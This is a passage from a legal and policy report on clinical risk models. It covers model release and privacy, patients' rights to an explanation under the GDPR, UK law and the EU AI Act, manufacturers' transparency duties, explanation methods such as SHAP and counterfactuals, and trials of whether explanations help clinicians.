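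Release under contract is more workable for hospitals. The university gives the model to the company, which gives it to the hospitals, on terms that forbid copying it, attacking it or passing it on. GRAIMATTER recommends these clauses in both the release agreement and the licence that final users accept. The clauses also matter in law. The Court of Justice has held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, and the EDPB lets regulators consider legal safeguards and restrictions on access. UK law also makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the controller's consent.

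But a contract doesn't bind someone who steals the model, and the university can't easily detect a breach, since an attack can look like an ordinary query. A contract also prevents open publication, so other scientists can't examine the model without signing one. For a large neural network, the best approach is probably to train it with differential privacy if it stays accurate enough, run patient-level attack tests, and then release it under contract to a few named hospitals. The thirty-parameter kidney model, trained on many ordinary patients, could probably be published in a journal article.

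The university will have to repeat this decision every time it refits the model, whichever route it takes. Each release under differential privacy weakens the overall guarantee, so two versions with ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of only ε = 2. Releasing several versions is also a risk without added noise, because someone who has two of them can compare them. If the only change was the removal of a few patients who objected, the difference between the two files comes entirely from their records, and those patients could be the easiest to identify. Teams can reduce this risk by removing patients in batches and adding new ones at the same time.

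## When can a patient demand an explanation?

A patient may ask why the kidney model gave her a particular score. Whether anyone has to answer depends mostly on how the hospital used the score. The GDPR's strongest right to an explanation applies when a computer makes an important decision about someone by itself, but most clinical models only advise a doctor.

### Three ways to use one score

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Articles 13 and 14 require a hospital that makes such decisions to tell patients about them in its privacy notices, and Article 15(1)(h) lets a patient ask about them, even after the decision. In both cases, the hospital must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the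 patient.

Suppose the software puts a 70-year-old's risk at 20% and alerts her doctor, who examines her, reads her notes and decides whether to stop the drug that strains her kidneys. The extra duties don't apply, because a person made the decision. The patient still has the ordinary right of access. Her score is personal data, so she can ask for a copy of it and of the blood results behind it, and have mistakes corrected. But she can't use Article 15(1)(h) to find out why the software put her risk at 20%. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

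A doctor who follows every alert is a harder case. She may agree with the software each time because she has checked, or she may press "accept" without looking. The most detailed test for telling these apart is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from the UK regulator (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The human has to play a real part in every decision, so occasional spot checks don't count. On a ward, the draft's criteria might work like this:

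| What the draft expects of the human | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision while it can still change | Sees the patient before anyone stops the drug | Countersigns a list of changes at the end of the shift |
| Has authority to decide otherwise | Can keep the patient on the drug | Needs a manager's approval to override the software |
| Understands the system and its limits | Knows which results the model can't take into account | Knows only that the model is "accurate" |
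| Considers the relevant data | Reads the blood results and notes | Sees only a red flag |

The draft also recommends keeping a record of what the human did. Without one, a hospital would struggle to show that its doctors did more than approve the system's output.

Suppose a kidney clinic has more referrals than appointments. Its software scores every referral, then books patients who score 15% or above within two weeks and everyone else within twelve. Nobody checks the list, so these decisions are solely automated. Staff chose the 15% threshold, but designing a system doesn't count as taking part in its decisions. Under the ICO's draft, a decision can be significant because it affects access to medical treatment. The answer might differ if the clinic gave early appointments to everyone over 75, because the software would then be applying a rule set by a person without making its own assessment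 of the patient.

Some clinics would mix these approaches, with a nurse reading the referrals that score 15% or more and nobody reading the rest. Patients whose referrals score below 15% would then receive a solely automated decision, even though they are the most likely to suffer if the model is wrong.

### When the score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected an argument in a credit case similar to one a hospital might make, that its software only produces a number and staff decide. A lender in Germany had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

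The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, set three conditions for Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, the Court concluded that the score played "a determining role" and that producing it was itself a decision.

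The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

This reasoning could also apply to a risk score that doctors rarely override. The Court looked at what usually happened after a poor score, not at whether bank staff were free to decide otherwise. If doctors stop the drug after 97% of alerts, a patient could argue that the score plays a determining role in her care too.

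The hospital has good counterarguments, though. Doctors may follow most alerts because most alerts are right. If they would have stopped the drug in 900 of those cases anyway, the score changed what happened in only 70. A silent trial could show how often they would have stopped it without the score. The gap that worried the Court is also narrower in a hospital, because the hospital is usually the controller for the scoring and the software company only its processor, so the hospital can't say that somebody else holds the explanation. The judgment also depended heavily on its facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores.

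A ward alert is probably not an automated decision under SCHUFA if doctors really examine the patients. A score that sorts a waiting list probably is one, even if a clerk signs the list each morning.

If Article 22 does apply, the Dublin clinic can't lawfully run the automated list, however well it explains the results, unless Irish law authorises the list or every patient on it explicitly consents. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision uses health data, the hospital must also have either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. The condition that hospitals normally rely on to treat patients isn't enough. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would reword Article 22, mainly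 to loosen the contract exception, which public hospitals seldom need.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in 2025, in another case about credit. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

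The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the check. The company went to court, claimed trade secrecy and lost in 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

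The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

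In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The Court reasoned that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision to properly use their right under Article 22(3) to give their view of it and contest it. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

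Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For the kidney model, the formula would be the equation for p with some thirty weights filled in, which would be complete and accurate but useless to most patients. A forty-page account of how the software turns laboratory results into inputs would fail for the same reason. The Court also held that a controller still owes an explanation when its system is complex, so a hospital can't refuse one on the ground that its model is a neural network with millions of parameters.

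As a middle course, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is easy to produce for the kidney model. A 70-year-old with raised creatinine who takes the drug scores 20%. She would have scored about 10% without the drug and about 7% with normal creatinine. At 58 she would have scored just under 15%, and her doctor would have received no alert. A hospital can make such comparisons for any model by running it again with altered inputs, even if nobody can interpret its parameters.

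These comparisons describe how the software's score changes, but patients could easily take them as medical advice. Stopping the drug would halve this woman's score but might not halve her risk, because people who take the drug may differ from other patients in ways the model doesn't account for. The suggestion also comes from a case about credit profiles and is only an example of what a national court could accept. A court might require more for a decision about someone's health.

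The explanation must also describe the processing actually applied to the patient. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the profile it had described to CK and the one that led to the refusal. A hospital therefore needs to know which version of the model scored a patient and what data the model received at the time. A general description of the current version might not explain her score correctly.

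Trade secrecy doesn't justify an outright refusal. If the controller thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the patient may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake. A hospital that buys a model should therefore make sure its contract requires the supplier to provide the information needed for an explanation.

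### The argument over whether the right existed

The judgment largely settles a dispute that began in 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. Other researchers and journalists had said that the new law would let people demand reasons for decisions made by algorithms. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that the law mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, and that recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Wachter and her colleagues read Articles 13 to 15 as a right to learn how a system works in general, which a controller could satisfy before making any decision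 about anyone.

Critics, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that this requires some account of their own case. The CJEU took much the same view. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h) and gave more weight to the right's purpose than to how legislators had drafted it.

The 2017 paper also warned that any right to an explanation would be narrow, because it would cover only solely automated decisions with significant effects. This warning has held up better, as that is still the threshold. In a later paper with Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that controllers should tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. They called this a counterfactual explanation, and the Court's suggestion is very close to it.

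### The UK's new articles

Like *EDPS v SRB*, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't bind UK courts. The UK has also replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*:

- Article 22A defines solely automated and significant decisions.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use special category data.
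- Article 22C sets out the safeguards that people must have.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, for example on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An online shop, for example, can now let software refuse credit without meeting one of the old exceptions.

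Hospitals gain much less, because Article 22B still restricts decisions that rely even partly on health data. The Leeds trust may make such decisions only if the patient explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. If the trust relies on a contract or the law, it must also show a substantial public interest. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) applies the restriction even to small amounts of special category data, including information that a system infers. The kidney score depends on blood results, so the restriction applies to it.

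Consent is an awkward basis for automating a waiting list, because a patient who needs an appointment may not feel free to refuse, and the trust would need a separate queue, run by staff, for those who did. Legal authorisation might be a better route. Under the ICO's draft, a general statutory or common-law power can authorise automated decisions if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. NHS trusts have statutory functions, so Leeds could try this argument, whereas the EU GDPR requires a law that both authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. But the trust would have to explain why a nurse couldn't read the referrals, which will be difficult if there are only 60 a week.

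Where a decision is allowed, Article 22C requires the controller to inform the person about it and let her comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the controller should give information about the particular decision, including the factors behind it and how to challenge it, rather than just repeat the privacy notice. According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), the controller must provide information when it collects the data, when the person asks, and when it makes an automated decision. An EU patient, by contrast, would normally have to ask for an explanation of her own result.

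The time limit is less helpful. The controller must respond to a challenge without undue delay and within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. Even a month can be too slow, since it is a third of a twelve-week wait and a sudden kidney injury can develop in days. The ICO's draft lists how long people have to reverse a decision's effects among the factors that should shape the process, so a hospital would struggle to justify always taking the full month.

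None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the older guidance remains until the regulator finishes the new version (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). On 13 November the Information Commission still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), which it will take into account when it enforces the law. The law firm Slaughter and May expected the code this year, but the regulator was collecting evidence to inform it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), so 2027 now looks more likely. Until then, hospitals have a detailed draft that the regulator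 may still change.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a patient to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, here the hospital, of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, so the right still applies when a doctor is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

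However, the right covers only the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage. Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to the kidney model, which is high-risk as a medical device rather than as an Annex III use, or to most software that reads scans, heart traces or skin images. Ankolekar writes that the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to explain decisions to those affected, which is a broader duty than Article 86 contains.

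Suppose a man arrives at a Dublin emergency department with chest pain, and triage software puts him in a slow queue and a nurse agrees. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, he could ask what part the software played and what the main reasons for the decision were. If another program then misses a blood clot on his chest scan and a doctor sends him home, the Act gives him no right to an explanation of that decision, even though it could kill him. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, as does the Act's duty to tell people that an AI system is helping to decide about them.

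This difference is hard to justify by the risk involved. The legislators may have been thinking mainly of public authorities, employers and insurers, who often make decisions about people without meeting them, and may have assumed that doctors already have to explain their decisions to patients.

The 2026 amendment does not seem to have postponed the Article 86 right to an explanation, but the right will have little effect until the Annex III rules start in December 2027. The grace period for older systems also seems to cover this right, so a patient might have to wait until August 2030 to use it against a public hospital that installed its triage software in 2026.

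### Informed consent

Doctors' duty to explain mainly concerns treatment. The leading UK case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the risk, the shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients know of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

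Irish law reached a similar position earlier. In *Fitzpatrick v White* (2007), the Supreme Court of Ireland confirmed that doctors must warn of the risks that a reasonable patient would consider material. The claimant had learned of the risk of his eye operation only about half an hour beforehand. He lost his case, but the judges were uneasy about such late warnings.

If the doctor in Leeds or Dublin recommends stopping the drug, she must therefore explain what might happen if the patient stops and what the alternatives are, such as lowering the dose and repeating the blood test the next day. No appeal court in either country seems to have decided whether she must also mention the software. The best argument for telling the patient is that the software can affect the risk. If the doctor knows that the model often overestimates risk in women over 70, and the score is her main reason for stopping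 a drug that works well, a reasonable patient would want to know. It is hard to see why the software matters if she would have given the same advice without the score. The National Commission has proposed that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care. This would remove the doubt, but it isn't yet a legal duty.

Consent law covers only treatment that a doctor proposes or should have offered, so it does little for a patient whose score was wrongly low and whose doctor saw no reason to act. Patients also usually enforce it by claiming compensation after harm has occurred, and they normally have to show that they would have chosen differently. If a patient suffers serious harm, hospitals in England have a statutory duty of candour to tell her what happened, and Irish law has required disclosure of the most serious incidents since 2024.

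### A letter to a patient

The strongest duty to explain applies to the automated waiting list. Suppose the Leeds trust has a lawful basis for it, and the software has scored a 70-year-old who takes an anti-inflammatory drug and whose last hospital blood test was normal. Ankolekar recommends telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. Together with Article 22C and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, that suggests a letter like this:

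> Your kidney clinic appointment is on 24 May. A computer program decided how soon we would see you, and no member of staff checked its decision. The program estimated that you have a 7% chance of a sudden kidney injury. Out of 100 people with the same estimate, we would expect about 7 to have one. We see people with an estimate of 15% or more within two weeks, and everyone else within twelve weeks. Three things affected your estimate most: your age (70), your anti-inflammatory tablets, and your blood test on 3 March, which showed a normal level of creatinine. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys are not working well. If that test had shown raised creatinine, the program would have estimated 20% and we would have offered you an appointment within two weeks. If you did not take the tablets, it would have estimated 3%, and your waiting time would have been the same. Please do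 not stop taking them without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. The program uses only hospital records, so it does not take account of tests at your GP surgery or how you feel. If something is missing or wrong, or you disagree with the decision, please call the clinic. A kidney nurse will look at your case, can give you an earlier appointment and will reply within two working days. You can also ask for a copy of the information that the program used. If you are passing much less urine than usual or feel very unwell, call 111 now. Do not wait for your appointment.

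The sentence about raised creatinine is the most useful one in the letter. If a GP found a high level last week, the patient can see that the program used an old result and that a correct one would get her an earlier appointment. A letter saying only that the trust had used "your age, medicines and test results" would be true but give her nothing to challenge. The letter also promises a reply in two working days, because waiting the full month the law allows could harm her kidneys.

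The Dublin clinic would owe much the same explanation if a patient asked for one and Irish law allowed the automated list. But if a nurse read each referral properly and used the score as one consideration, neither hospital would have to send the letter. A hospital might still choose to, since it takes little work once the software can fill in the numbers.

Patients may not understand the explanation. Ankolekar cites estimates that 22% to 58% of people in the EU have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, and warns that too much technical detail makes patients defer to their doctor. She suggests judging an explanation by whether patients can answer questions about it afterwards. The Leeds trust could show a draft to twenty people from its waiting list and ask each why the appointment is in May and what they would do if their GP had found something new. If several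 couldn't answer, the trust would need to rewrite the letter.

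## What must clinicians and hospitals be told about a model, and do explanations help them?

Most patients will never ask why the kidney model gave them a particular score, but a doctor may have to act on it within minutes. She might want general information about the model, including its purpose, whose records the team trained it on, how often it is right and where it fails. She might also want the reason for a single output, such as why one patient scored 20%. UK and EU law requires a good deal of the general information but very little about single outputs.

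### What the manufacturer must put in writing

Annex I of the MDR already requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use that state the device's purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance and its remaining risks, in terms suited to the users' training. Great Britain's 2002 Regulations take a shorter list from an older directive. Neither text mentions training data or requires accuracy figures by sex or ethnicity.

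Annex I also requires manufacturers to try to design a risk out first, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer that knows its software misreads one laboratory's results can't just tell doctors to double-check them if it could fix the software.

From 2 August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act will require more detailed instructions for high-risk medical devices. With invented figures, the kidney model's might look like this:

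| What Article 13 asks for | What the instructions might contain |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Estimates an adult inpatient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next 72 hours; not for patients on dialysis |
| Accuracy, and what could change it | Among 1,000 patients, 100 trigger an alert and 30 of those have an injury. Another 20 have an injury without an alert. Expect more errors if the creatinine result is over a day old |
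| Foreseeable risks, including misuse | Staff may read the absence of an alert as proof that the kidneys are healthy |
| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Finds 60% of injuries overall, but 48% in women over 75 |
| Details of the data, "when appropriate" | 160,000 training records and 40,000 test records, all from English hospitals |
| Changes planned in advance | Yearly refit; each new version must find at least 60% of injuries |
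| Measures for human oversight | The screen shows the creatinine result and its date beside the score |

The words "when appropriate" give a provider some room to leave out unfavourable figures, but it would be hard to justify omitting results for older women when the model scores nearly every adult on a ward.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to inform the hospital, but not individual doctors. Under Article 26, the hospital must appoint trained overseers, give them authority and support, and use the provider's information in its data protection impact assessment. If it has reason to think the model endangers patients, it must stop using the model and alert the provider and the regulator.

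Article 26 also requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before staff are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system at work. Legislators probably had employee-management software in mind, so it is unclear whether a hospital must inform a doctor who receives alerts about patients, though it would be sensible to do so.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

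The UK has guidance instead. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes the British approach as "Principles, not laws (for now)". In June 2024 the MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada issued joint principles, published in the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when available. According to Health Canada's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, they build on earlier principles from 2021, including one on how well clinicians and software perform together. The FDA describes them as "considerations", so a manufacturer does not break the law by ignoring them.

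### What it means to interpret an output

None of these texts specifies a technical method of explanation. In Osborne Clarke's compilation of the amended AI Act, Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available". Both phrases suggest that some lawful systems will have no such tools.

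To interpret a score of 20%, a doctor needs to know that it is the risk of a kidney injury within 72 hours, that about 20 in every 100 patients with this score have one, which results the software used, and what the software leaves out. She doesn't need to know the model's weights. Similarly, doctors usually interpret creatinine tests without knowing the chemistry.

The most reasonable reading of Article 13 seems to be that the provider must give staff enough to recognise a doubtful output and may choose how. A stricter reading can be argued for, because the article requires the system's "operation" to be transparent and overseers who see only a red flag can't notice a malfunction. The faulty update described earlier, which made the software treat raised creatinine as normal, is an example. But displaying the creatinine result that the software used would reveal that fault without any explanation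 method.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should add detail. The Commission could also trim Articles 13 and 14 where it finds that device law protects patients equally well. Instructions for use are an obvious overlap, but if the Commission also trimmed the entry on patient groups, hospitals could lose information that device law doesn't expressly require.

### Feature attribution

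A manufacturer that does want to explain single scores has several methods to choose from. Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. The best-known version, SHAP, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share assigned to input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S take this patient's values and the rest take those of a reference patient. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

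The patient in this example is 70, has raised creatinine and takes the drug that strains the kidneys. The reference patient is 50, has normal creatinine and does not take the drug.

| Inputs set to this patient's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Age | 3.2% |
| Drug | 3.9% |
| Creatinine | 5.7% |
| Age and drug | 6.9% |
| Age and creatinine | 10.0% |
| Creatinine and drug | 11.9% |
| All three | 19.8% |

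Creatinine adds 3.9 points if it changes first and 12.9 if it changes last. The average over all six possible orders is 8.1 points for creatinine, 5.6 for the drug and 4.3 for age. Adding these to the reference patient's 1.8 gives 19.8.

These numbers depend on the reference patient. If she were 70 instead of 50, age would get 0 points, creatinine 9.8 and the drug 6.7. Both sets of numbers are correct, and a doctor who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion about age.

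For a model with 30 inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows, so software often has to estimate the shares. Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula that imitates the complex model for inputs close to one patient's. A 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, warns that such explanations approximate the model, don't show causes and can be unstable.

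For images, the usual equivalent is a heatmap of the areas that most affected the output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, note that a heatmap shows which area a model relied on, but not what in that area it responded to. If a heatmap highlights part of a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to a tumour, or to a tube that doctors had already put in to treat one.

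Attribution can expose faults, for example when a patient's notes show raised creatinine but creatinine gets no points. However, software usually shows explanations alongside alerts, so clinicians usually don't see one for a patient who triggers no alert because the model wrongly scored them as safe.

### Counterfactuals and interpretable models

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have altered the model's result. It comes from running the model itself again with that change, so it involves no approximation. But one score has many such explanations, and the designers decide whether the doctor sees the one about creatinine, the drug or age.

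Some counterfactual explanations describe patients who couldn't exist. If a drug raised a patient's creatinine, for example, software can change either the drug or the creatinine level while keeping the other fixed, but a clinician can't. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart-care staff who compared three types of explanation liked SHAP best and wanted counterfactuals on demand for complicated cases. The researchers concluded that software should be limited to clinically realistic counterfactuals before anyone uses them to plan treatment.

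An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. A doctor can calculate a logistic regression's prediction by hand and check whether its weights make sense. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model for pneumonia patients that predicted lower risk for those with asthma. It did so because hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the model to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients.

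Even so, seeing the whole calculation doesn't prove that the weights reflect causes or that the model works in Dublin. The individual weights can also be hard to interpret when a model has 30 related inputs, such as several blood tests that rise together.

### Turning the AI Act into a design

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (XAI means explainable AI), worked through the AI Act's duties for a real system designed for coordinators who must decide which patients can leave a full intensive care unit. A neural network trained on records from 2017 to 2024 predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and their risks of death and readmission, but the system doesn't recommend whom to move.

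The team ran a workshop with clinicians, interviewed them and followed one on a ward round. It then designed a heatmap of the five measurements that most affected a prediction over the previous 14 hours, with red for those that lengthened the expected stay and green for those that shortened it. The developers expect to refit the network regularly, so they chose methods that work with any model. Hummel and colleagues argue that such a heatmap can help with the duties to reduce risk (Article 9), help users interpret the output (Article 13) and support human oversight (Article 14).

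Their legal classification is open to question. They think the system wouldn't need outside assessment even if it is a medical device, but software that informs treatment decisions usually needs it. They treat the system as high-risk because it could affect who gets care, which is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

More importantly, nobody has yet tested whether the heatmap makes clinicians less likely to follow a bad prediction, which it must do to count as a safeguard. Hummel and colleagues accept that an explanation doesn't show whether a prediction is right, and they warn against "XAI-washing" unsuitable systems.

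### Experiments on clinicians

An early large test of whether explanations help clinicians had discouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a sound model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

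Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance, though the researchers couldn't rule out that explanations helped by up to 7 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying outputs instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall but omits the larger fall among clinicians who saw no explanation. Explanations did not undo the biased model's harm in this trial, but the results don't show that they caused it.

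Some of the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have warned clinicians of bias, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, and doctors who don't know this will struggle to recognise the warning.

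Several other trials measured the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with advice from GPT-4. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed possible skin cancers. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans.

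| Trial | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation | Clear gain from the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 25.8 points more accurate than without AI | 17.7 points more accurate, with text from a language model | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 5.0 points more accurate than without AI | 12.2 points more accurate, with step-by-step reasoning | Yes, but weaker in some checks |
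| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* | 79.9% accurate | 82.7% accurate | Yes |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error of 15.7 days (23.5 without AI) | Average error of 14.3 days | No |
| Neurosurgeons in the 2026 review | 87.7% accurate (82.5% without AI) | 88.5% accurate | No |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but their figures give this limited support. When the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, the same as when they saw a wrong diagnosis with no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worst, because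 radiologists followed its first suggestion 80% of the time when that suggestion and its explanation were both wrong.

Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians. One reason may be that the task was very hard. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. With AI they reached about 33%, although the AI was right about four times in five, so they must also have passed over many correct predictions. Wrong predictions had a much larger effect in a second experiment, in which 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. With a written explanation, their accuracy rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 with a bare prediction. This is a reason to be careful with explanations given directly to patients.

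Averages also hide large differences between clinicians. Explanations helped 34 of the 76 dermatologists and made 20 worse. Some of the ten clinicians in the fetal-age study also did worse with explanations, and Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristic, including years of experience, that predicted who would benefit. However, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. This is compatible with the results for the public, because people with little expertise have the most to gain from good advice but are least able to spot bad advice.

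Clinicians want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of acute-care staff, 79% said that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, while 47% thought AI was reliable and accurate. More trust is useful only if the model is reliable. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor who compared two explanations of the same prediction preferred one because "it fits with my ground truth", and an explanation chosen because it matches what a doctor already believes will rarely change their mind.

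The wider literature is mixed and often weak. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI tools sometimes, but not always, improve decisions. The review of imaging studies rated only eight (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study in which explanations did help clinicians make that distinction.

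*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a trial in which AI literacy lessons failed to eliminate automation bias, and another study in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after using AI routinely. Hospitals may therefore need more than a training course to address Article 14's concern about automation bias.

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, as Xu and colleagues recommend, might help more. When physicians saw the AI's answer first, with a written explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the evidence for this advice is suggestive at best.

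### Should explanations be compulsory?

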